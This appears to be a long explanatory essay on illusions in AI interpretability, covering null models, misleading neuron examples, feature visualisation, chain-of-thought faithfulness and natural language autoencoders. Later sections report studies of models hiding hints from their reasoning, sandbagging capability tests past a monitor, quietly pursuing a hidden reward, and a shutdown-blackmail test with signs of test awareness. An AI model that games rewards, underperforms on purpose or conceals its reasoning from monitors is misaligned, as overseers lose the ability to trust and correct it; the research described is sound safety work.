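Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to stand out from noise. The threshold for probing with one feature was 0.035, so a gap like that between 0.69 and 0.72 could easily be noise in a single run. For interpretability it was 0.016, which suggests that the advantage of 0.90 over 0.87 is real but small. These thresholds come from a different autoencoder, so they are only a rough guide to the other results.

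Two of the tests did much worse. *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers remove the features most associated with gender. *Targeted probe perturbation* removes the features that matter most for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks whether probes for other categories still work. When researchers remove 500 features at a time, the autoencoder scores higher on both tests before training than after it.

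Chanin also built artificial data with known features and a perfect autoencoder constructed to have those features. Spurious correlation removal, at its usual setting, ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. Probing did better, and its scores generally rose as autoencoders captured more of the true features. But with 16 features per probe, nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99 on the simplest questions, even though their similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

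The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Even this test worked poorly for the comparisons researchers make most often, between slight variants of one design. Chanin trained four such variants three times each, and only 7 of 34 measures distinguished them with confidence. On several of the others, a different variant came out best in each round of training, so the random seed would in effect determine the winner in a study that reported only one round.

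### Choosing what to randomise

Random weights are only one kind of null model, and the right choice depends on the claim. A researcher who thinks that individual neurons carry meaning can apply a random rotation to a layer's activations. The rotation mixes the neurons together but preserves everything a linear probe could read, so if the rotated "neurons" look just as meaningful, the original ones were not special. Comparing the finished network with snapshots from earlier in training can show when a mechanism appeared, and randomising a single block of layers can show whether that block matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several of these checks need no more compute than a single run of the network, so compute is rarely a good reason to leave them out.

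The same paper calls beating a null model "a low bar". The grammar probes did so in BERT's middle layers, but, as with any probe, that doesn't show that BERT uses the information they found. Beating a null model also rules out only the possibility that the method would have found as much in a network without the mechanism. In the network with two pathways, the circuit containing only A would easily beat circuits from randomly wired networks but still leave out B.

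## Why do wrong explanations feel like understanding?

Guided Backpropagation gives much the same saliency map for a trained network and one with random weights. But its maps pick out the shapes in a picture, so someone looking at one may well feel that they can see what the network responded to. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout argues that scientists and laypeople alike treat this sense of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct.

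Trout thinks the feeling of understanding is just a kind of confidence, and that two biases inflate it. People are generally too sure of their judgements, and once they know how something turned out, they tend to think it was obvious all along. Alchemists surely had the feeling, and Galen presumably had it when he blamed melancholy on black bile. But Darwin also found his theory satisfying, and the physicist Jean Perrin was nearly certain that molecules exist, and both were right. Perrin's feeling alone would not have distinguished him from the alchemists, but his confidence rested on very different experiments that had all given the same value.

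Nobody has time to investigate everything fully, so we need some signal that we have thought about a matter enough. In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen suggests that we keep investigating while we feel confused and stop when we feel a sense of clarity. This is a sensible shortcut, but its mistakes are hard to notice because we stop looking for the evidence that would reveal them. It is also easy to exploit. Real understanding makes it easier to classify cases, see connections and explain things to others, but a conspiracy theory can make all of this even easier because it doesn't have to fit the facts. Nguyen presents the idea as a plausible hypothesis that would account for a range of findings, not as something an experiment has established.

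Trout argues that scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge explanations by tests and predictions. Nguyen replies that this may suit a scientific community with decades to spare, but not people making everyday decisions. Interpretability researchers are in both positions. A team can test its main claim thoroughly, but a researcher scrolling through hundreds of features has to decide within seconds which ones to examine further.

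The feeling of insight carries some information. *What about False Insights* found that people had stronger "aha" experiences when they solved a problem correctly than when they got it wrong. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* reliably produced false insights using anagrams that looked like words participants had been led to expect, and these too felt weaker than true ones. But people can also mistake an insight about one thing for evidence about another. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, people judged general claims about the world, each presented with an anagram to solve. They rated a claim as truer if they had solved its anagram, and truest if the solution had come with an "aha", even though solving the anagram was no evidence for the claim. Similarly, a researcher who suddenly spots what ten example sentences have in common might become more confident in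 a claim about the network, even though the discovery was only about the sentences.

### Zippers and brain scans

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people overestimate their understanding of everyday things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. Next, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

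One likely cause is that people confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that the English question "How does this work?" can mean either. Someone who can connect a phone to a wireless speaker may feel they know how the connection works, though they know nothing about radio waves. Similarly, a researcher who knows that an attention head raises the score of the right name may feel they know how the head picks out that name.

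Irrelevant detail can also make an explanation more satisfying. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and "frontal lobe brain circuitry", which added nothing to either explanation.

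The participants were 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts. Experts liked the good explanations less when neuroscience was included.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study online with 430 people. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated good explanations 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20. Adding neuroscience again raised ratings, mostly among people with less expertise. Unlike the original study, this one found no sign that neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones, but the team had hoped for 1,000 participants and may have missed a small difference. Experts were no better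 than anyone else at telling good explanations from bad, and some gave 2 or 3 points to explanations that explained nothing.

The team also had ratings from 887 biology and biochemistry students, who each saw one version of the "curse of knowledge" explanation in class. The students rated the good explanation higher without neuroscience (0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2) than with it (0.28). But this was only one item, and ratings in the online study varied about as much between items as between good and bad explanations. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 people, which found that neuroscience has a mild but real effect on laypeople.

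Neither length nor pictures explain the effect. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that people prefer longer explanations, but that neuroscience adds to an explanation's appeal independently of length. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that brain images added nothing to the effect of the text. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found that a brain image has little or no influence.

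The effect may not be limited to neuroscience. Väth and colleagues cite work by Hopkins and others, who found that, in several sciences, people prefer explanations with irrelevant details from a more basic level. Descriptions of neural networks can easily include such details. "The model flatters users because it tends to agree with them" is circular. "The model flatters users because agreement features in layer 14 become active" is almost as circular, but it sounds like a mechanism. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* adds that people like explanations that give the phenomenon an uninformative label. None of these experiments used explanations of neural networks, so we can only guess how strongly the effect applies to them.

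### What does neuron 221 respond to?

A common way to interpret a neuron is to run a large collection of text through the network and read the passages that activate the neuron most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for neurons in BERT's final layer. When they used 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. With Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events on particular dates, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. With sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

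The team then checked how common this was. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the team had chosen them. Each set contained either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all the neurons), or random sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% |
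| A random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% |

The patterns are mostly real, since the annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences. But they aren't evidence that a neuron has a special meaning, because a random direction produces them just as often. The team counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets.

BERT turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, which we can treat as a position in space. Sentences on similar subjects tend to lie close together. The activation of neuron 221 is one of the 768 numbers, so it measures how far a sentence lies along one axis. The ten sentences with the highest activation are the furthest along that axis. They often lie close together, so they share a subject whether or not the neuron has anything to do with it.

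Another dataset occupies a different part of the space. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could usually tell from the 768 numbers which dataset a sentence came from. The furthest point along the axis is therefore in a different neighbourhood, with a different subject. Suppose the activations of one neuron look like this:

| Dataset | Subject | Range of activations |
|---|---|---|
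| Questions | Songs | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Questions | Programming | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Questions | Cooking | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| Encyclopedia | Dated events | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Encyclopedia | Chemistry | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Encyclopedia | Villages | 0.0 to 0.4 |

The top ten questions will all be about songs, and the top ten encyclopedia sentences will all be about dated events. Someone who saw only the questions would call this a song neuron and miss that it responds almost as strongly to battles. They would have seen only 10 of the 164,246 sentences, about 0.006 per cent.

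Unusual sentences make this worse. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1 per cent of Quora sentences furthest from the others filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when the team removed the most distant 10 per cent. The annotators also contributed, as some found nearly three times as many patterns per set as others.

### Pictures of something the unit never sees

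Researchers studying image networks can turn random noise into an image that strongly activates a neuron, instead of searching a dataset for one. Olah counted this technique, called *feature visualisation*, among the advantages these researchers have over neuroscientists.

It avoids the problem with datasets, but the image may still be misleading about what the neuron normally does. Suppose a unit computes

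output = d + 10 × ReLU(s − 1)

Here d measures how much the image looks like a dog, and s measures how strongly it shows a swirling pattern. Suppose that d is never above 5 for any image, and that s never reaches 1 in a photograph. The second term is then always 0 for photographs, so on them the unit detects only dogs. In random noise, however, s may already be above 1, and the search can then increase the output much faster by adding swirls than by making the image more dog-like. If s reaches 3, the swirls contribute 10 × (3 − 1) = 20, four times the maximum value of d. The finished image shows swirls, and a researcher would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the unit detects them.

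In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues added circuits to real image networks to make their feature visualisations show arbitrary pictures, unrelated to how the networks behave on natural images. A developer who wanted to mislead an auditor could presumably do the same. The team also found that unmodified networks process feature visualisations very differently from natural images, so a visualisation can mislead even when nobody intends it to.

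They also proved that feature visualisation can be a reliable guide only to a very small class of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general. If we knew that a unit just added up the pixels with fixed weights, we could work out the relative sizes of those weights from the image that activated it most. Without such knowledge, we learn only how the unit responds to that one image, and it could respond to others in almost any way.

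### What people do with explanations

People can also draw the wrong conclusions from accurate explanations. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The models all gave the same predictions, but some used a few facts about the apartment and others used many. Only some people could see how their model calculated a price.

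People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following its advice when it was good. People who saw the model's own formula, which is a completely faithful explanation, were also worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. This is surprising because one of the main arguments for transparent models is that people can catch their errors.

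Professionals have similar difficulties. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur's team observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197, all using two popular tools. One tool builds models that add up a separate curve for each input, so users can see exactly how each input affects the prediction. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for an existing model's prediction among its inputs. Many participants trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Kaur (2024) cites several more studies in which practitioners and laypeople over-trusted such tools and misjudged the model or its data.

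These people worked with fairly simple models of tabular data. Someone reading an attribution graph of a language model has a much harder task, and no formula to check the graph against. But interpretability researchers usually know their tools far better than the data scientists did, and an automated agent might use the same explanation differently from a person. So the exact results may not carry over, but they give little reason to assume that an explanation will help people just because it is clear.

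### Which habits help?

Rozenblit and Keil's experiment suggests that writing out the mechanism step by step is an easy remedy, because people who do this become less sure that they understand it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* indicates that even asking specifically about the mechanism lowers people's sense of understanding. But Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found in three preregistered studies that explaining how a zipper works also made people report knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Writing out an explanation may therefore make people more modest in general without showing them which of their beliefs are wrong. A researcher who wrote out a false account of one circuit could also lose confidence in a true account of another.

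Comparing rival explanations side by side seems to help people spot the bad one. In a second study, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins asked 255 people to choose between a good explanation and a bad one. They generally chose correctly, but not when only the bad explanation mentioned neuroscience. This suggests that researchers who compare two accounts of a network should give both the same amount of technical detail. The experts in the online replication showed that expertise protects people less than one might hope.

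The BERT study provides the best evidence for a habit specific to neural networks. Testing a second dataset was enough to show that the song neuron's apparent meaning was misleading, and the sets of random sentences showed how often annotators find patterns even in sentences chosen at random. Looking at the whole range of activations also helps. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted a dataset's sentences by activation, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Only two of the 5! = 120 possible orders of five groups are steady, so chance alone would produce a steady trend 2 ÷ 120 ≈ 1.7 per cent of the time. The actual figure was between 23 and 30 per cent in each dataset.

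BERT's neurons carry information about words, but the ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly are a poor guide to it. Only 1.9 per cent of neuron-word combinations had a steady trend in all four datasets, so most of what a researcher found in one dataset would not have held in all the others.

Another habit is to test an explanation by predicting new cases before looking at them, since people can nearly always make an explanation fit results they have already seen. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, and formal models, which leave less room for reinterpretation. Heck's arguments are strong, but the paper does not test experimentally whether researchers who adopt these practices end up with fewer illusions.

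Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, warn that scientists often mistake having a model that predicts a phenomenon well for understanding it. Their example is Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was most likely. He also explained in words why the answer was right, but the same reasoning would have given wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem.

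The choice of which cases to predict therefore matters a great deal. Automatic scores for sparse autoencoders are already based on predicting which words activate a feature, yet features from random networks still scored well. Someone who believed that neuron 221 detects questions about songs could hold back half of the Quora questions, predict that the ones that activate the neuron most would also be about songs, and probably be right. The prediction would fail only when they tried it on Wikipedia or a novel.

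## Can words produced by a model explain what it computes?

Rozenblit and Keil's participants overestimated how well they understood a zipper. People can also be wrong about why they did something, and psychologists have studied such self-reports for about fifty years. Text produced by language models raises a similar problem. A chatbot can write out its reasoning before it answers, and researchers have trained other models to describe a network's activations in words. Both kinds of text are easy to read, but they may describe the computation inaccurately.

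### What people can report about themselves

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked for their reasons, people may infer them from the situation and from general beliefs about how people decide. Šekrst and Geld's review of this research includes Smith and Miller's 1978 objection that Nisbett and Wilson's evidence compared individual reports with effects across whole groups, so it could not show what any one person had access to.

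In a 2005 experiment on *choice blindness*, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, and sometimes secretly swapped the faces before asking for a reason. Many people didn't notice the swap and explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected. A later analysis found few systematic differences in wording between these explanations and those people gave when the faces weren't swapped. The researchers could tell that the explanations given after a swap were wrong only because they had recorded the original choice.

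Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux (1978) described a patient who had undergone surgery to separate the brain's hemispheres. They showed a chicken claw to the hemisphere that controls speech and a snow scene to the other. The patient's left hand picked a picture of a shovel, presumably because of the snow. The speaking hemisphere hadn't seen the snow, and the patient said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

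K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that some verbal reports are good evidence. People can often report information they are attending to during a task, such as an intermediate result in mental arithmetic. They are less reliable when they have to infer why they did something, so someone may correctly report what they considered and still be wrong about why they made a decision. Fox and colleagues (2011) combined 94 studies and found that simply thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, whereas having to describe or explain one's thinking changed performance.

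### Chain of thought

A language model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. It looks more like thinking aloud than a later justification. The model takes this text as input when it writes the answer, so the text can be part of the computation. Researchers change the text or the prompt to test whether the chain of thought plays this role.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted errors, and the models often gave the same answer anyway, so the answer often didn't need the written steps. The steps may still have played a part, because a network with two pathways that can each produce the answer keeps its answer when it loses one of them. Turpin and colleagues found stronger evidence that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reaches its answer. When they put biased hints into prompts, the hints changed the models' answers,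 but the models didn't mention them in their stated reasons.

Chen and colleagues repeated the hint test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. Some hints were innocent, such as a professor's opinion, while others came from unauthorised access to the answers. According to Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, the reasoning rarely mentioned the hints the models used. Denamganaï also cites Li and Siegel (2025), who studied models that deliberately did badly on capability tests while a monitor read their reasoning. The monitor missed 16 to 36 per cent of successful attempts. In another test, MonitorBench, researchers plant a decisive factor in the prompt and check whether the reasoning reveals it. Models told to hide the factor mostly left it out rather than disguising it.

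How much a model discloses also depends on its training. Anwar and colleagues (2026) found that further training can make a model's reasoning more informative to a monitor. They also proved, under idealised assumptions, that training can change how often a model states a belief without changing the belief. A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint is therefore weak evidence that the hint had no effect.

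Sometimes a model's written reasoning is right but its answer contradicts it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they call "answer thrashing". Claude Opus 4.6's written calculations kept arriving at the correct answer, 24, but the model repeatedly answered 48.

### Turning activations into words

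A model's activations may contain information that its written reasoning leaves out. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), a method for describing activations in English. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA learns to rebuild activations from a code, but its code is text instead of a set of active features.

An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt in which one activation replaces a word, and writes four or five short passages describing that activation. The *reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and predicts the original activation from the description.

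The team trains both parts to reduce the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation, h̄, would have a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. Suppose the average squared distance of activations from h̄ is 0.5, and the average squared error of the reconstructions is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7.

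The reconstructor learns by ordinary training because the right answer is known for every description. The team trains the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to good reconstructions.

This loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be English. Two further steps keep it readable, the first of which is a *warm start*. Unmodified copies of the model produce nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because they have never received one before. The team asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This step alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

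The second step is a penalty during reinforcement learning that grows as the verbalizer's word choices drift from what it learned in the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose.

The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE measures how closely the reconstructions match the activations, not how many statements in the descriptions are true.

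The verbalizer begins as a copy of the model, but it interprets one stored activation from one layer after the model's computation has finished. Šekrst and Geld compare this process to self-knowledge in the philosopher Peter Carruthers's theory, which holds that people learn what they believe by interpreting themselves much as they interpret others.

### Rabbits, mice and rewards

The team's first demonstration uses a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 ends the next line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break, before it wrote that line, referred to a rabbit. This fits an earlier finding by Lindsey and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance.

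To test the description, the team edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the results:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They then added a multiple of Δ to Claude's own activation at the line break. When the change was large enough, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some lines came out garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

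This edit contained the word "mouse", so it may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asks Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. Claude almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward, though the descriptions of its activations do. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to Claude's activation at a single position. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edit contained no request for odd numbers, so it must have worked less directly. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of Claude.

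In a third case, the team gave Claude an arithmetic problem and a rigged calculator. The right answer was 491, the calculator returned 492, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and relied on it. An attribution graph, which doesn't depend on the verbalizer, supported this account. It showed that both numbers influenced the answer, but Claude's own result had more influence.

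### How often are the descriptions false?

The description of the rabbit couplet also contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. This is *confabulation*, the invention of content in a fluent account. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured it by having another model extract the checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the text Claude had read. The verbalizers' rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat through training.

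Broad themes were more reliable than details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer got the subject right but named a source that the text didn't include. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. The team therefore advises reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking anything specific.

Studies of open models are less reassuring. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that during standard training, descriptions become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also gain more and more unsupported details. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, had a language model judge whether claims were plausible. Denamganaï reports that the share judged plausible fell from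 21 per cent after the warm start to 7.6 per cent at the end of training. These studies used different models and standards from Anthropic's, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

Zhang and Turner also warm-started one NLA on implausible statements. Its final FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal version, even though 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. A high FVE is therefore not evidence that the text is plausible, let alone true.

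One reason is that most individual claims barely affect the reconstruction. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed the salient, specific claims in an NLA's descriptions one at a time and found that only about 2 per cent of them detectably affected the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that deleting true claims harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but they describe this trend as noisy and the reconstructor as a weak check on any single claim.

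Training can target confabulation directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final phase in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This substantially reduced false claims about the text, but when they continued this training for longer, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge can also check claims only against the text, so it cannot directly correct a false claim about what the model was planning.

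### Picking out a state or describing what it does

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld objected that reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation, even when it works perfectly. Suppose a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second is meant to explain what it does. If the reconstructor can recover the activation from the first part alone, the score doesn't depend on whether the second part is true. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only if the new words happened to alter the reconstruction.

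The two-neuron network for absolute values shows that a description can have zero reconstruction error and still be wrong about the computation. For x = −3, the network's hidden activations are 0 and 3. Suppose a verbalizer writes "x is −3, and the network will now flip its sign". A reconstructor can work out both activations from "x is −3", so the error is zero. But the interchange test ruled out the sign explanation, since the network adds a positive part and a negative part.

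Denamganaï proves more generally that no reconstruction score can detect a consistent relabelling. Suppose the verbalizer writes "x is 3" when x is −3 and "x is −3" when x is 3, and the reconstructor has learned to reverse the swap. Reconstruction is still perfect, but both descriptions are false when read as English. The warm start and the penalty make a wholesale swap unlikely in a real NLA, but they don't keep a claim accurate if the reconstructor doesn't use it.

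In the editing experiments, changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description changed Claude's answer, which seems to answer Šekrst and Geld's objection. Šekrst and Geld respond that the new word picks out a different region of activation space, and the reconstructor produces an activation in that region. Whether the activation plays the role described is a separate question, which the team answered by changing Claude's activations and looking at its output.

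That seems right, but it also shows that an NLA makes such claims easy to test. Šekrst and Geld themselves propose a procedure like this one. A researcher edits the part of the description that explains what the activation does. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the researcher marks the claim as unverified. If it does change, the researcher adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

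The rabbit and reward experiments only partly pass this test. Their evidence came from the model's own output, as it did in the swap from Texas to California. But adding "mouse" to an activation might change the rhyme even if the model had not planned one. A stricter test replaces the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description. This had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently produced "mouse" when done at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

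The reward experiment has a similar gap. Šekrst and Geld point out that Claude may have responded to the added vector as it would to a prompt that penalised even numbers. In that case, the result shows that Claude can use such information, but not that the original activation was a belief about reward. Comparing the added vector with a random one doesn't rule this out. It would help to add the same vector in a conversation that doesn't involve reward. If Claude switched to odd numbers there too, the experiment would be poor evidence for the original description.

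### Whose knowledge is it?

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge of the world, so it can add facts that the activation doesn't contain. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with two earlier kinds of verbalizer that answer questions about activations. On a common set of factual questions, the better one averaged 64 per cent for one family of models, the same as a model that saw only the original text and no activations.

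They then invented people with a home country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained a model on their biographies. The verbalizers, which had no access to the biographies, had to answer questions about these people from the model's activations. When the attributes fitted the stereotypes associated with each name, the better verbalizer got the country right 72 per cent of the time. When the team shuffled the attributes between people, its accuracy fell to 3 per cent. With wholly invented names and attributes, both verbalizers scored zero on every question.

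The reverse test may be more worrying. The team taught facts about the invented people to the verbalizer but not to the model it was describing. The verbalizer got 12 to 45 per cent of the answers right, depending on the question, although the model knew none of them. Some of these could be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, which removes most of the mismatch between the two but makes it harder to tell where a fact in a description came from. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a deliberately misaligned model, some descriptions named a fictional study from that model's training data. The verbalizer was a modified copy of the same model, so information about the study could already have been in its weights.

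Other experiments show that verbalizers can get information from activations. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four verbalizers on models trained to keep a word secret. The verbalizers had not been trained on the secret word and the models never wrote it, so the verbalizers could get it only from the activations. They named the correct word, out of 20 possible words, in 17 to 65 per cent of trials.

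However, the verbalizers' stated confidence did not reliably distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. For a model hiding the word "blue", one verbalizer gave both a correct and an incorrect answer with 100 per cent confidence. Asking it the same question twenty times was more informative, as it gave the correct answer in 75 per cent of samples and the incorrect one in 10 per cent.

Bazzani and Mossing found a different kind of hidden information. They tested whether the small model Qwen3-8B could judge when a book was written, a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. With almost every phrasing of the question, it did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone on some of these tasks, so the text did contain the clues. Qwen's activations apparently encoded more of them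 than it could report.

### Can a reader tell a true account from a false one?

A description may contain real information and still not help someone choose between two accounts of what a model is doing. Denamganaï tested this on two open models with public NLAs. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts and false versions that changed one or two claims. Another model read the NLA's description of one activation and picked the account that fitted it best. The score is the share of false accounts that rank below the true one, so guessing gives 0.5.

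When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, the score for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.857. The descriptions clearly identified the conversation. Against the altered versions, the score was only 0.615. Part of even that came from clues in the wording, because the judge scored 0.563 with the description of a different conversation. The description therefore closed about 12 per cent of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score:

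(0.615 − 0.563) ÷ (1 − 0.563) ≈ 0.12

The figure for the other model, Gemma 3 12B, was about 26 per cent. A judge that read the conversation itself closed almost the whole gap, so these questions don't require an NLA.

Denamganaï also asked whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint sometimes changed the answer and sometimes pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The two kinds of prompt look alike, but a simple probe on the activations could partly tell them apart. On one set of questions, it correctly ranked a random pair, with one prompt of each kind, 73 per cent of the time for Qwen and 87 per cent for Gemma. Yet none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint.

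These results come from two fairly small models and a single position in each prompt, so descriptions from other positions might have mentioned the hint. Still, they suggest that an NLA can omit the same information that a chain of thought omits. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar hint test on Qwen3-8B and found that neither longer training nor a better NLA design helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe is some evidence against this, though the models and tests were different.

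More training doesn't reliably fix such omissions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of Claude's activations became more informative as the FVE rose. In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing tracked scores on a wider range of tests over 500 rounds of training, averaging the results of 12 runs. Every score rose in the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but two of the scores fell. One measured whether descriptions revealed the technique behind a maths answer that Qwen gave without written reasoning, and the other whether they revealed a book's historical period. Scores for finding secret words kept rising for most of the training.

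Bazzani and Mossing's explanation is that descriptions have limited space, so details that help reconstruction can crowd out details an auditor would want. A developer can't tell from the loss when this has started.

### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Developers most want descriptions of a model's activations to reveal things the model doesn't write down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude finds out that an engineer plans to shut it down, and it has a chance to blackmail him. In one run, Claude chose not to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations contained the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

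Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that descriptions showed signs that Claude was aware of being tested in 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, though Claude never voiced any suspicion there. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1 per cent in real conversations.

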